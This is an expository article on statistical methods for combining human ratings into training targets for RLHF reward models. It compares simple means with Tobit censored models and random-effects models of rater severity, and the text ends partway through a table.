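# Combining human ratings to train reward models: simple averages versus censored and random-effects models

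## Ratings, reward models and the choice of an average

A reward model is a machine-learning model trained on human ratings to give each of an AI system's answers a single score, in place of a human rater. Chatbot developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. They also use it to pick the best of several drafts. In both uses, the scores depend on ratings from people who disagree with one another.

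Suppose three raters score the same answer 55, 70 and 100. The obvious number for the reward model to learn is the mean, 75. Alternatives include censored regression, which treats a score at the top of the scale as "this much or more", and random-effects models, which allow for raters who score low whatever they read. Whether these methods work better than the mean depends on the ratings and, to a surprising degree, on the criterion used to compare them.

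### From ratings to a reward model

One or more language models write several answers to a prompt, such as a request to explain a tax form, and raters score each answer. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had people drag a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and recorded its position as a number from 1 to 100, without showing raters the number. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, used a five-point scale from 0 to 4 and at least three raters per answer. Each rated answer is an item, and the developer combines its ratings into one number, the training target.

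The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a new last layer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write its score as $r(x,y)=\eta^{\top}\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is the list of numbers by which the language model represents prompt $x$ and answer $y$, and $\eta$ is a list of weights. Training on ratings then means choosing the weights (and usually adjusting the language model underneath as well) to make the squared error small, summed over all items $i$ with targets $t_i$:

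$$\sum_i \bigl(t_i - r(x_i,y_i)\bigr)^2 .$$

A developer could skip the averaging and train on every single rating. Under squared error this changes less than one might think. For an item with ratings $y_1,\dots,y_n$ and mean $\bar y$,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-r)^2 \;=\; n(\bar y-r)^2+\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-\bar y)^2 ,$$

and the last term does not contain $r$, so training cannot affect it. The reward model still moves towards the mean, and items with more ratings simply count for more. The simple mean is, so to speak, built into squared error. Anyone who wants a different target has to compute it and put it in the mean's place, or else change the loss.

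Many developers ask raters to choose between two answers to a prompt instead of rating each one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry model as the basis of the most common training objective for reward models. This model puts the probability of picking answer A over answer B at $\sigma(r_A-r_B)$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the answers' rewards and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the fit unchanged.

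Ratings compare well with choices as training data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both for the same answers and trained reward models on each. They tested the models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The best squared-error model, trained on ratings, reached 93.0, and the Bradley-Terry models, trained from scratch on choices, reached 91.5 to 92.7. This lead is small and comes from one benchmark. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports a large advantage for squared error across many starting models on the same family of data, though a much smaller one for the stronger starting models. Ratings lose some detail, however. Wang and colleagues found that in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, raters still consistently preferred one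 answer, a preference that no average of the helpfulness scores can recover.

### Bounded scales and clustered ratings

A rater who has given one answer 100 on a slider that stops at 100 cannot score a better answer any higher, so ratings pile up at the ends of the scale. In the HelpSteer2 data, the average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4 because strong language models nearly always write coherently. The pattern was more extreme in a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project on generating research questions, where over 85% of the ratings on a 1-to-5 scale were either 1 or 5.

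When ratings pile up at one end of the scale, a simple mean is biased because errors there run mostly one way. A rater whose considered view is 95 can set the slider 30 points too low, but at most 5 points too high, so the mean of such ratings shifts towards the middle of the scale. The Tobit model, the standard form of censored regression, tries to correct this by treating opinions as a bell curve that continues past the end of the scale and estimating its centre. But a given pile-up may not be a cut-off bell curve. Ratings that crowd both ends, as in the *IntelliAsk* pilot, could just as well come from raters who treat a five-point scale as a yes-or-no question, in which case there is no hidden curve for the model to recover.

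Ratings are also clustered by rater, item and prompt. In PRISM, 1,500 people produced 68,371 ratings, about 46 each. One item may receive several ratings, and several items share a prompt because developers want to compare answers to the same question. Ratings within a cluster resemble each other, so 46 ratings from one person carry less information about the answers than one rating from each of 46 people.

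The most important cluster for averaging is the rater. Some raters are severe, meaning they score lower than others regardless of the item. With three ratings per item, a rater who scores 15 points below the others lowers the mean by 5 points. If different people rated two answers, part of the difference between the answers' means may come from differences in the raters' severity. Kirk and colleagues concede that slider scores are less comparable between people than rankings are. They chose the slider partly because it records how strongly someone prefers an answer, and partly because researchers can convert ratings into rankings but not the reverse.

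Differences in severity between raters matter less when the same person scores all the answers to a prompt. In PRISM the person who wrote the prompt scored every answer to it, and in HelpSteer2 raters scored the two answers to a prompt one after the other. A rater who is consistently 15 points too severe lowers both scores equally, so the difference between them doesn't change. Severity still matters when training compares scores across prompts, as a squared-error fit does. It is hard to correct for in HelpSteer2 because the roughly 1,000 raters seldom had sets of items in common, and without that overlap it is hard to tell a severe rater from one who happened to get poor answers.

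### A running example

Suppose each answer gets three ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. Each answer has a latent quality, an unobserved value on the same scale, and each rating is that quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the sum falls below 0 or above 100, the rater records the nearest limit. Any consistent differences between raters are in addition to this random error.

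In the middle of the scale, the mean of three such ratings has a standard error of $20/\sqrt{3}\approx 11.5$ points, so two answers whose latent qualities are 10 points apart are ranked correctly only about 73% of the time. Halving the standard error would take twelve ratings per answer. Most of the uncertainty here comes from having only three ratings, and no formula for combining them removes it.

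When an answer's latent quality is 90, near the upper limit of 100, about 31% of its ratings are exactly 100, and two-thirds of sets of three ratings contain at least one 100.

Real slider data make the figure of 20 plausible. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) converted the scores of a reward model built from PRISM data to the slider scale and compared them with held-out ratings. The typical gap was 25.5 points with one conversion for all raters and 23.3 points with a separate conversion for each rater. These gaps include both the reward model's errors and the raters' noise. If the noise is 20 points, independent model errors of about 12 points would account for the rest of the 23.3-point gap, because the squares add ($20^2+12^2\approx 23.3^2$).

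### Three meanings of "outperform"

A statistician may say that one method outperforms another when its estimates are closer to the latent quality of each item. This is the natural standard for theory and for simulations, where the researcher sets the true values, but with real ratings the true values are unknown.

With real data, anyone can hold back some ratings and see which method predicts them better. A method that does well on this test has learned something about how people use the scale, including how severe they are and their habit of stopping at 100, neither of which is a property of the answer.

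A developer mostly cares whether the method gives a better reward model or a better trained system. The usual measure of a reward model is pair accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the answer people preferred gets the higher score. It depends only on the order of the scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking a reward model learned from comparisons for accuracy on pairs held out of training, calibration (whether the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies), and the behaviour of the system trained with it.

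Raj left the reward model unchanged and fitted a straight line, $\alpha_j r+\beta_j$, for each of 1,394 raters to predict the rater's slider position from the model's score $r$. For raters with few ratings, he pulled the line towards the average line (shrinkage). Compared with using a single line for everybody, this reduced the prediction error from 25.52 to 23.33 points, or 8.6%, but left pair accuracy unchanged at 0.6834.

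The tie occurs because a line that slopes upwards keeps scores in the same order. Suppose the reward model gives two answers 60 and 70, and a severe rater gave them 40 and 52. A line with slope 0.8 and offset −5 turns 60 and 70 into 43 and 51. The predictions are now off by 3 points and 1 point instead of 20 and 18, but the second answer still scores higher. An upward-sloping line therefore cannot change pair accuracy or the choice of the best draft out of several. One rater in the sample had a slightly negative slope, but this did not affect the measured accuracy. Raj found a 5.7% improvement on the held-out Bradley-Terry loss, which depends on how far apart two scores are as well as on their order.

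Raj corrected scores after training, so the tie may not hold for a developer who corrects the ratings before training. Correcting them earlier changes what the reward model learns, which can change the order of its scores. The case still shows that a lower error in predicting ratings is not by itself evidence that a reward model ranks answers better.

A reward model that ranks responses better does not guarantee a better system after training. Raj cites a 2025 study by Rezk and colleagues that used a benchmark of personal preferences. In that study, the rank correlation between a reward model's pair accuracy and the accuracy of the system it guided was only 0.08 to 0.31, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

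Few experiments ask people to judge the trained system, but one is indirectly relevant. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four language models without knowing which was which. The researchers had trained one model on everyone's pooled preferences and another with a learned profile for each person. Participants preferred these two to a generic model and to a model that received a description of the user in its instructions. The margin between the pooled and personalized versions was small. Both versions learned directly from pairs of answers, without a reward model, so the experiment does not test averages against random effects. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that tracking who expressed which preference necessarily improves the finished system.

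### Latent quality or the average score people give

The yardsticks reflect a choice of training target. In the earlier example, the answer has a latent quality of 90, but a large crowd would give it an average score of about 86 because ratings cannot exceed 100. A simple mean of three ratings is an unbiased estimate of the 86 if the three raters resemble the crowd, and it doesn't require assuming a bell curve. A censored model estimates the 90, which is the average the crowd would have given if the slider had no end.

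The 4-point gap is a bias of the mean only if the goal is to estimate latent quality. If the goal is to estimate the average expressed score, the censored estimate is off by 4 points. The best single guess of a new person's rating under squared error is also 86, so the user of a censored model has to convert 90 back into 86 before making a prediction.

Which of the two a developer should want depends partly on the raters' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgements to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or their verdict may carry authority because they are a representative sample of the public. Coyne discusses yes-or-no and pairwise judgements, so applying these roles to slider ratings is a small extrapolation.

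If raters supply evidence about a fact, such as how accurate an answer is, the slider is a measuring instrument, and correcting for its upper limit makes sense, as it would for a thermometer that stops at 40 degrees. Correction also makes sense when raters extend the designers' judgement, if the designers themselves see differences among the top answers. If raters hold authority, a score is closer to a vote, and a developer who counts someone's 100 as 112 based on a fitted curve gives that person more weight than the slider offered anyone. When the aim is to learn what a community thinks, the choice depends on the question. The mean suits "how would people score this?", while "how satisfied are they?" may call for estimates beyond the end of the scale.

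The wording of the scale also affects whether censored regression is appropriate. The top of the PRISM slider was labelled "Perfect". For a rater who takes that word literally, nothing can be better than a 100, so a latent quality of 110 would have no meaning. Another rater may give a 100 to a very good response and would go higher if the scale allowed it. Censored regression assumes that every 100 is of the second kind, and whether that is right cannot be determined from the ratings at the limit.

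## Theory: what the ends of the scale do to an average

The Tobit model turns this assumption into a formula. It treats raters' opinions of an item as normally distributed, where the mean $m$ is the item's latent quality and the standard deviation $s$ is the spread of opinion. The slider records any opinion below the lower limit $L$ as $L$ and any opinion above the upper limit $U$ as $U$.

The model comes from economics. Tobin (1958), in *Estimation of relationships for limited dependent variables*, wanted to explain household spending on durable goods, which is zero for many households in a given year. Amemiya (1982), in *Tobit Models*, says that Tobin fitted the model to 735 households and that Arthur Goldberger named it Tobit in 1964 because it resembles the probit model for yes-or-no outcomes. Economists used it little before 1970, but large surveys of individuals and faster computers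 then made it common. Tobin's version had one limit, at zero. Rosett and Nelson added a second in 1975, and modeling slider ratings requires both because a slider has two ends.

### How the model reads a rating

Write $\phi$ for the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ for the area to its left (in the previous section $\phi(x,y)$ meant something else, the features of an answer). A rating $y$ inside the scale contributes $\frac{1}{s}\phi\left(\frac{y-m}{s}\right)$ to the likelihood, as in ordinary regression. A rating at a limit contributes the probability of an opinion at or beyond it:

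$$\Pr(\text{rating}=U)=1-\Phi\left(\frac{U-m}{s}\right),\qquad \Pr(\text{rating}=L)=\Phi\left(\frac{L-m}{s}\right).$$

Fitting the model means choosing the $m$ that maximizes the product of these terms. For the ratings 55, 70 and 100, with $s$ fixed at 20, the best $m$ is 78.4, while the simple mean is 75.

Amemiya describes an algorithm that computes the Tobit estimate by repeated averaging. It replaces each rating at the limit with the average opinion that the current estimate implies beyond the limit, takes an ordinary mean, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. Here the 100 ends up at about 110.2, and the mean of 55, 70 and 110.2 is 78.4. So when the spread is known, a Tobit estimate is an average of the ratings in which each 100 counts as more than 100.

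This can change which of two answers ranks higher. Suppose one answer gets 70, 100 and 100, and another gets 91 three times. Their simple means are 90 and 91. The Tobit estimates, again with $s=20$, are about 101 and 91, because each 100 counts as roughly 116. Which order is right depends on whether the two raters who gave 100 would have gone higher if the scale had allowed it.

### Compression near the limit

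If the model is correct, what does the simple mean estimate? O'Neill (2022), in *Type I Tobit Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for Censored Outcome Regression*, gives the expected recorded value with two limits. Near the top of the scale the lower limit hardly matters, and the formula reduces to

$$E(\text{rating})=m\,\Phi(a)-s\,\phi(a)+U\,\bigl(1-\Phi(a)\bigr),\qquad a=\frac{U-m}{s}.$$

The last term is the share of ratings at the limit times the limit itself. The other two terms are the contribution of the opinions that fit on the scale. With $s=20$ and $U=100$:

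| Latent quality | Share of ratings at 100 | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 7% | 69.4 |
| 90 | 31% | 86.0 |
| 105 | 60% | 94.3 |
| 120 | 84% | 98.3 |

A gap of 15 points between latent qualities of 90 and 105 shrinks to about 8 points between the expected ratings, because the derivative of the expected rating with respect to $m$ is $\Phi(a)$, the share of ratings below the limit. One more point of latent quality therefore adds 0.93 points to the expected rating when latent quality is 70, 0.69 when it is 90 and 0.40 when it is 105.

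Health economists have used this slope as a shortcut, multiplying a latent difference by the share of people below the limit. The shortcut works only for small differences, because the share changes as the latent mean changes. For the gap of 15, it gives 10.4 points using the share at 90 and 6.0 using the share at 105, while the correct figure is 8.2. Pullenayegum, Tarride and colleagues (2011), in *Calculating Utility Decrements Associated With an Adverse Event*, found that the bias was often above 10% in published examples and grew with the size of the difference and the number of people at the ceiling.

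A developer who only wants to know which answer is better loses some information to compression, but much less than the table's drop from 15 points to 8 would suggest, because the limit also reduces the noise. Single ratings have a standard deviation of 20 in the middle of the scale, but 14.9 for the answer at 90 and 10.0 for the answer at 105. With three ratings per answer, the gap would be 0.92 of its standard error without compression, compared with 0.80 after compression.

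A similar result holds for regression. Amemiya reports Greene's proof that least squares on censored data multiplies every slope by the same factor, the share of observations not at the limit, if the predictors are jointly normal and the Tobit model is otherwise correct. Under these conditions, if a reward model has a linear last layer and 30% of the ratings are at 100, each weight would be 70% of its correct size and the ranking of answers would not change.

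This is an idealisation, because real features need not be normal. Amemiya warns against relying on the rule without knowing how it behaves when the predictors have another distribution. Goldberger worked out a non-normal example for a related practice, discarding the observations at the limit. Two slopes that should both have been 1 came out at 1.111 and 0.887. Unequal distortion like this does change rankings, because it alters the features' relative weights.

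Kosmidis and Zeileis (2024), in *Extended-support beta regression for [0, 1] responses*, provide a rough check on real data. They reanalysed an experiment in which 570 students, or teams of two, chose what proportion of their tokens to put into a lottery with a positive expected return. About 7% of them invested nothing or everything throughout. Greene's rule would predict slopes at 93% of their Tobit values. The published least-squares slopes run from about 85% to 97% of the Tobit ones, so the average shrinkage is about right but the uniformity is only approximate. (Their Tobit model also allows the spread to differ between groups, so the comparison is not exact.)

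### When the order survives and when it reverses

If two items have the same spread, their expected ratings keep the order of their latent qualities, because the slope $\Phi(a)$ is positive everywhere and a higher $m$ therefore means a higher expected rating. The same holds for a distribution of any shape if the better item's opinions are the worse item's, all raised by the same amount. Raising them lowers no recorded rating, and it raises every rating below the upper limit except those that stay at the lower limit. With enough raters, the simple mean therefore gives the right order.

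This no longer holds when the spread differs. The derivative of the expected rating with respect to $s$ is $-\phi(a)$, which is negative, so the expected rating falls as raters disagree more, because the slider caps high opinions but not low ones. Kosmidis and Zeileis also note that in censored regression generally, anything that changes the latent spread changes the average recorded response.

Suppose one answer has $m=92$ and $s=5$, so nearly everyone likes it about equally, and another has $m=95$ and $s=30$, so many raters love it and some dislike it. Their expected ratings are about 91.9 and 85.4, which puts the answer with the higher latent quality 6.5 points behind. If the first answer is unchanged, any spread above about 13 on the second is enough to rank it below the first.

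Adding raters does not fix this, because it only brings each simple mean closer to its expected value, and the expected values are compressed in one case and in the wrong order in the other. With three ratings per answer, the 6.5-point gap is about 0.6 of its standard error, so random variation will often obscure it. With 300 ratings per answer, the gap is 5.7 standard errors, and the simple means will almost certainly put the answers in the wrong order.

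The reversal is a mistake only if the developer wants to compare latent means, because the second answer does get the lower average score.

It is hard to tell from existing data how much the spread of ratings varies between answers, because few datasets have many ratings of the same answer. In the PRISM data, Kirk and colleagues looked at 44 cases where one participant happened to receive identical answers to a prompt, and 40 where at least two participants rated the same prompt and answer. Scores from the same person stayed within a narrow range, so the researchers suggest treating gaps below 5 to 10 points as ties. Scores from different people varied more, so $s$ includes a good deal of disagreement between people as well as unsteadiness in moving a slider. Disagreement presumably differs more than unsteadiness does between a question about abortion and one about arithmetic. Part of the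 disagreement comes from differences in raters' severity, which random effects can model separately.

A standard Tobit model may not correct the reversal either, because it assumes the same spread for all items. If an analyst fits one with a common spread of 20 to very many ratings of the two answers above, the estimates settle near 92.6 for the first answer and 91.1 for the second. Most of the gap is gone, but the order is still wrong. Getting 92 and 95 requires a separate spread for each answer, and three ratings are far too few to estimate one.

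Using the median is a simpler remedy. If more than half of the opinions lie below 100, lowering those above 100 to 100 doesn't change the median, so with many raters the medians here would be 92 and 95. Amemiya notes that this idea underlies Powell's least absolute deviations estimator, a regression method for censored data that doesn't require errors to be normal or have equal spread. But with only three ratings per answer, the median is less precise than the mean in the middle of the scale. With $s=20$, its standard error there is 13.4 points, compared with 11.5 for the mean.

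### What does a rating of 100 mean?

This reasoning assumes that some raters would go above 100 if the scale allowed it. In *Clipped Matrix Completion*, Teshima, Xu and colleagues (2018) support this assumption with a natural example. Someone gives a film five stars, then sees a much better one and can only give five stars again. They also show histograms from well-known recommendation datasets, in which ratings rise towards the top of the scale and stop abruptly. The histograms are weaker evidence than the example, because users who thought five stars was the right rating would produce the same concentration of ratings at the top.

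The method for recovering values beyond the limit modifies squared error. The loss is the usual squared difference when the rating is below the limit, but when the rating is at the limit, any prediction above it has zero loss. With a limit of 100, a reward model trained this way could score an answer 115 without penalty if its rating was 100. The method does not assume a bell curve, but it has to learn from other ratings how far above the limit an item belongs. In a small example with a limit of 10, it restored hidden values of 15 and 16 as 14.9 and 15.9, because the users and items followed a strong common pattern that the remaining entries revealed.

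Treating top scores as censored is plainly right in some settings. Kosmidis and Zeileis discuss a reading test on which 13 of 44 children got a perfect score. Harder questions would have separated those 13, so a perfect score shows only that a child's ability was at or above the highest level the test could measure. A similar test for raters would have them choose between two answers that both scored 100. The nearest existing evidence is the HelpSteer2-Preference finding that raters often preferred one of two equally scored answers. That finding covers equal scores anywhere on a five-point scale, so it may reflect the scale's coarse steps as much as a maximum score that is too low.

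The PRISM slider was fine-grained, and participants had a reason to use it carefully. Kirk and colleagues explain that the highest-rated of up to four models continued the conversation after the opening turn. A participant who wanted to keep one of two excellent models had to rate it above the other, so they could not place both at the top of the slider. Some scores just below 100 may therefore reflect a comparison with the other answers more than a judgement of how far the answer fell short of "Perfect".

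Treating a true endpoint as a cut-off can also bias estimates. In *Analysis of Health Utility Data When Some Subjects Attain the Upper Bound*, Pullenayegum, Tarride and colleagues used data from a diabetes study to simulate health scores whose true values could not exceed 1. The Tobit estimates were biased. Ordinary least squares was unbiased in large samples, and with robust standard errors it gave acceptable confidence intervals for samples of about 100 or more people. They recommend least squares for economic evaluations, where a value above full health would make no sense.

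A chatbot answer rated 100 can be as good as an answer to that prompt can get, or its quality can exceed what the scale can record. If a prompt asks for the capital of Peru, "Lima" is a complete answer, so 100 is its full score. But if a rater gives 100 to the best wedding speech they have seen, a better one may well be possible. A single Tobit model treats both ratings as censored and estimates the quality of both answers as above 100 in the same way. It seems more sensible to decide by type of task whether to treat a rating of 100 as censored.

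### Normal errors, equal spread and perfect scores

Even where ratings at the limit are censored, the Tobit model's estimate of how far opinions go beyond it depends on the assumption that they follow a bell curve. If the errors are non-normal or unequal in spread, the Tobit estimates generally converge on the wrong values. Amemiya contrasts this with ordinary regression, where least squares still converges on the right slopes. Correlated errors are less of a problem, since Robinson proved in 1982 that the Tobit estimates remain consistent under fairly general forms of correlation over time.

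The most alarming figures in Amemiya's survey concern a harsher version of the problem, in which the analyst never sees the observations at the limit. Hurd drew half of his data from a distribution with standard deviation 0.5 and half from one with standard deviation 1. In the worst case, the estimate of a mean of −1 tended to −121. Errors that large are unlikely with slider ratings, because the analyst knows how many ratings are at 100, which makes the estimate much more precise. But in both cases, an estimate outside the observed range depends heavily on assumptions about the part of the distribution nobody observed.

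To check the bell-curve assumption, Nelson proposed in 1981 to compare the share of observations away from the limit with the share the fitted model predicts. A large mismatch is a warning that the bell curve is wrong. This can catch a bad fit inside the scale, but a good match would not prove that opinions beyond 100 exist. O'Neill replaces the bell curve with a flexible mixture of several, which improved predictions in some simulations with non-normal errors. A mixture takes many more ratings to fit, so it only makes sense when all items share one error distribution.

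If an item's ratings are all at the limit, its latent quality has no finite best estimate. When all three raters give an answer 100, the likelihood is $\bigl(1-\Phi((100-m)/s)\bigr)^3$, which keeps rising as the latent quality $m$ increases. With $s=20$, 21% of answers with a latent quality of 105 get 100 from all three raters. Teshima and colleagues note the same limitation in their method, which cannot restore a table whose entries are all at the ceiling, however many there are.

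A prior distribution, meaning an assumption about how latent quality varies between answers, makes the estimate finite, but the estimate then depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose latent qualities centre on 70 and an answer receives three ratings of 100. Its most probable latent quality is about 98.5 if the standard deviation is 15, and about 112 if it is 25. The simple mean is 100 in both cases. The three ratings provide no basis for choosing between 98.5 and 112, but the analyst can estimate the standard deviation from all the other items, as a random effect for items does.

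### Ordered categories

Many rating scales have five points instead of a hundred, and critics object to any averaging of ratings on these scales. Raykar and Yu, in *Annotation models for crowdsourced ordinal data*, call it incorrect. They argue that the numbers 1 to 5 express only an order. Because the step from 1 to 3 may not equal the step from 3 to 5, they say that sums and differences have no meaning, and that one may report a median but not a mean. They take this argument from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who made it in 1946.

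Ordered-category models don't fix the distances between ratings in advance. In one of Raykar and Yu's two models, a rater has a continuous latent impression of an item and a set of thresholds $c_1<c_2<\dots<c_{K-1}$, and gives category $k$ when the impression falls between $c_{k-1}$ and $c_k$. Each rater has their own thresholds, which the analyst estimates from the data, so two people who perceive items equally well can still give them different numbers. A Tobit model instead takes the scale's numbers as given and treats only ratings at the ends as censored. Nelson (1976), in *On a General Computer Algorithm for the Analysis of Models*, treated both as cases of one general form. The top category in an ordered-category model still has no upper limit, so an item with only top ratings has no finite estimate here either.

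The usual defence of the mean is that it works well enough when raters use the categories fairly evenly. One can check this with the threshold model itself. If all raters share the same thresholds, the expected score on a scale from 1 to $K$ is

$$E(\text{score})=1+\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Phi\left(\frac{m-c_k}{s}\right).$$

Every term rises with $m$, so when the spread is equal, the mean keeps the items in order however uneven the thresholds are. Stevens's objection therefore applies much more to the size of the differences than to the ranking.

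The size of the differences depends on how raters use the scale. If each of five categories receives a fifth of all ratings, and latent impressions over the whole dataset follow a bell curve, the thresholds between categories lie 0.59, 0.51 and 0.59 standard deviations apart. This spacing is nearly even, so the mean is close to a linear measure in the middle of the scale. If the shares are instead 2%, 3%, 5%, 20% and 70%, from the lowest category to the highest, the distances become 0.41, 0.36 and 0.76. The step between the top two thresholds is then about twice as long as the others, and 70% of ratings show only that the impression was above the top threshold. The mean is therefore a workable approximation for five-point ratings when raters use the categories evenly, but a poor one for an attribute like coherence in the HelpSteer2 data, where most answers score near the maximum.

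Raykar and Yu compare their models with majority voting, in which the most common category wins, but not with the mean, which they reject. They use the ratings to estimate a yes-or-no truth, such as whether a lesion is malignant. On seven radiologists' ratings of colon scans, the area under the ROC curve (the chance that a malignant case ranks above a benign one) was 0.70 with majority voting and 0.88 and 0.93 with their two models. Majority voting ignores the order of the categories, which the mean uses, so these gains do not show how much an ordered-category model would improve on averaging. Finding out whether such a model helps as the loss for training a reward model would take separate experiments.

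### Beta regression and extra mass at the ends

For sliders, the main alternative to Tobit is beta regression. It rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and models them with a beta distribution, which is confined to that interval and can be skewed. With mean $\mu$ and a precision parameter $\varphi$, the variance is $\mu(1-\mu)/(1+\varphi)$, so the spread narrows as the mean approaches either end of the scale. The model includes no latent opinion beyond the limits, and $\mu$ is the average expressed score.

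Beta regression cannot handle a rating of exactly 0 or 1, because the density there is either zero or infinite. A common fix is to shift all ratings slightly inwards, but Kosmidis and Zeileis show that the size of this arbitrary shift can affect the conclusions. In the data on children's reading, the evidence for an interaction between IQ and dyslexia went from weak to strong as they varied it.

A hurdle model treats ratings at the limits separately. It gives a rating some probability $\pi$ of being exactly 1 and uses a beta distribution for the rest, with a similar term for 0 if needed. Cragg (1971) proposed early models of this kind in *Some Statistical Models for Limited Dependent Variables*. They described purchases of durable goods, and different factors could govern whether a household buys and how much it spends. For ratings, this approach suits the view that "fully satisfied" is a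 separate judgment rather than a point far along the slider.

With an upper limit only, the expected rating is $\pi+(1-\pi)\mu$, so a top rating counts as 1 and no more. For a single item, fitting $\pi$ and $\mu$ separately gives nearly the same answer as the simple mean. Any gain must come from pooling information across items, for example by learning that a certain kind of prompt often gets perfect scores.

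Kosmidis and Zeileis combine the two views in one model. They stretch the beta distribution so that it runs from $-u$ to $1+u$, then move any value outside the scale to the nearest end. When $u$ is zero, this is ordinary beta regression. As $u$ grows without bound, the model becomes a Tobit model with two limits. Their final version averages over values of $u$ and estimates their mean from the data, so the analyst does not have to choose in advance how far opinions extend past the ends of the scale.

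In the lottery experiment, the estimated mean of $u$ was about 0.1, or a tenth of the scale at each end. The AIC, a standard measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, was 167.7 for this model and 173.0 for Tobit (lower is better). The BIC, which has a heavier penalty, was nearly the same for both, at 219.8 and 220.8. The 570 observations therefore gave only modest evidence about the shape of the distribution beyond the limits. With three ratings per answer, that shape can be estimated only by assuming that many answers share it.

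## Theory: what differences between raters do to an average

So far the raters of an item have been interchangeable, and the spread $s$ has covered both one person's unsteadiness and disagreement between people. Separating the two takes a model with a term for each rater. If $y_{ij}$ is the rating that rater $j$ gives item $i$, the crossed model is

$$y_{ij}=\mu+q_i+b_j+e_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, and $q_i$ is how far the item's quality is above or below it. The rater's offset $b_j$ is positive for a lenient rater and negative for a severe one, and $e_{ij}$ is noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. *Calibration with confidence* (MacKay, Kenna and colleagues, 2015) traces the model to R. A. Fisher, who used it in 1940 to analyse crop trials, and notes that assessment panels rarely use it.

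Fisher's method estimates every offset freely. The random-effects version treats qualities and offsets as draws from two bell curves, with standard deviations $\tau$ and $\omega$, and estimates both from the data. Neither version limits how high or low a rating can go, so both describe ratings best in the middle of the scale.

### Why offsets cancel in a balanced design

For given standard deviations, fitting the random-effects version means choosing the qualities and offsets that minimise

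$$\sum_{i,j}\frac{(y_{ij}-\mu-q_i-b_j)^2}{\sigma^2}+\sum_i\frac{q_i^2}{\tau^2}+\sum_j\frac{b_j^2}{\omega^2}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $q_i$ to zero gives

$$\hat q_i=\frac{n_i}{n_i+\sigma^2/\tau^2}\,\bigl(\bar y_i-\hat\mu-\bar b_i\bigr),$$

where $n_i$ is the number of ratings the item received, $\bar y_i$ is their simple mean, and $\bar b_i$ is the average estimated offset of the people who gave them. In Fisher's version the fraction in front is 1.

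In a balanced crossed design, every rater scores every item being compared, so $n_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are the same for all items. The estimated quality is then the simple mean minus a constant, times a positive constant, so the simple mean and the fitted model give the same ranking. This holds in every dataset, however large the offsets and however few the raters.

Balance is needed only among the items being compared. So if a developer only compares answers to the same prompt, and the same people score all of those answers, modelling severity does not improve the ranking.

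The proof requires each rater's offset to stay constant. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) allows a rater to be harsher on some of the subjects they rate than on others, and allows a score to depend on the subject rated just before. A rater who dislikes long answers, or who marks an answer down because the previous one was excellent, shifts the comparison between answers even in a balanced design. With one score per rater and item, the crossed model can only treat these deviations as noise.

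Rater offsets cancel between items partly because a simple average weights all scores equally. MacKay and colleagues ask assessors how sure they are of each score, and give confident scores more weight. A lenient assessor may be surer about one item than another, so the weighted offsets no longer cancel and the method has to estimate them.

### Different raters for different answers

Suppose two answers both have a quality of 70. The raters of one answer have offsets of +10, +10 and 0, and the raters of the other have offsets of −10, −10 and 0. Even without noise, the simple means are 76.7 and 63.3, a gap of 13.3 points between equally good answers.

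If the developer assigns raters at random, such gaps favour no answer systematically, but they add to the error of the mean. With three different raters per item, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2+\omega^2}{3}}.$$

If the noise has a standard deviation of 20 points and the rater offsets have one of 10, the standard error of an average of 3 ratings is about 12.9 points, compared with 11.5 if the offsets were known and subtracted. If the offsets' standard deviation is 20, the standard error rises to about 16.3, but it is still 11.5 with known offsets. Knowing the offsets therefore reduces the error as much as increasing the number of ratings per answer from 3 to 3.75 with the smaller offsets, or to 6 with the larger ones.

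The effect on ranking is smaller. If different raters score two answers whose qualities are 10 points apart, the chance of ranking them correctly falls from the earlier 73% to 71% when the raters have unknown offsets of 10, and to 67% when the offsets are 20.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, fitted random-effects models to six datasets of ratings of machine-generated text, with all scores rescaled from 0 to 1. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.26. In three datasets, the offsets had a standard deviation of 0.07 to 0.11, enough to raise the error of a simple mean by 11% to 16%. The milder case above, with offsets of 10 and noise of 20, raises it by 12%, so that case is the realistic one.

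In the other three datasets, the estimated spread of the offsets was zero, but the raters could still differ in severity because the models also gave each rater a separate deviation for each text generator. These deviations had standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.13. Some of what looks like severity may therefore be a preference for one generator's writing, which a single offset per rater cannot remove.

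### The cost of estimating offsets

Nobody knows the offsets in advance. A rater's severity only shows in comparison with other people's scores for the same items, and those people have offsets of their own. Suppose a large pool of raters each score $N$ answers, with three raters assigned at random to each answer. If the analyst estimates the offsets by Fisher's method and subtracts them, the average error variance of the corrected means is approximately

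$$\frac{\sigma^2}{3}\cdot\frac{N}{N-1.5}.$$

The second factor is the price of the estimation. With noise of 20 and offsets of 10, the typical errors in points are:

| Answers per rater | Simple mean | Fisher's method | Random offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
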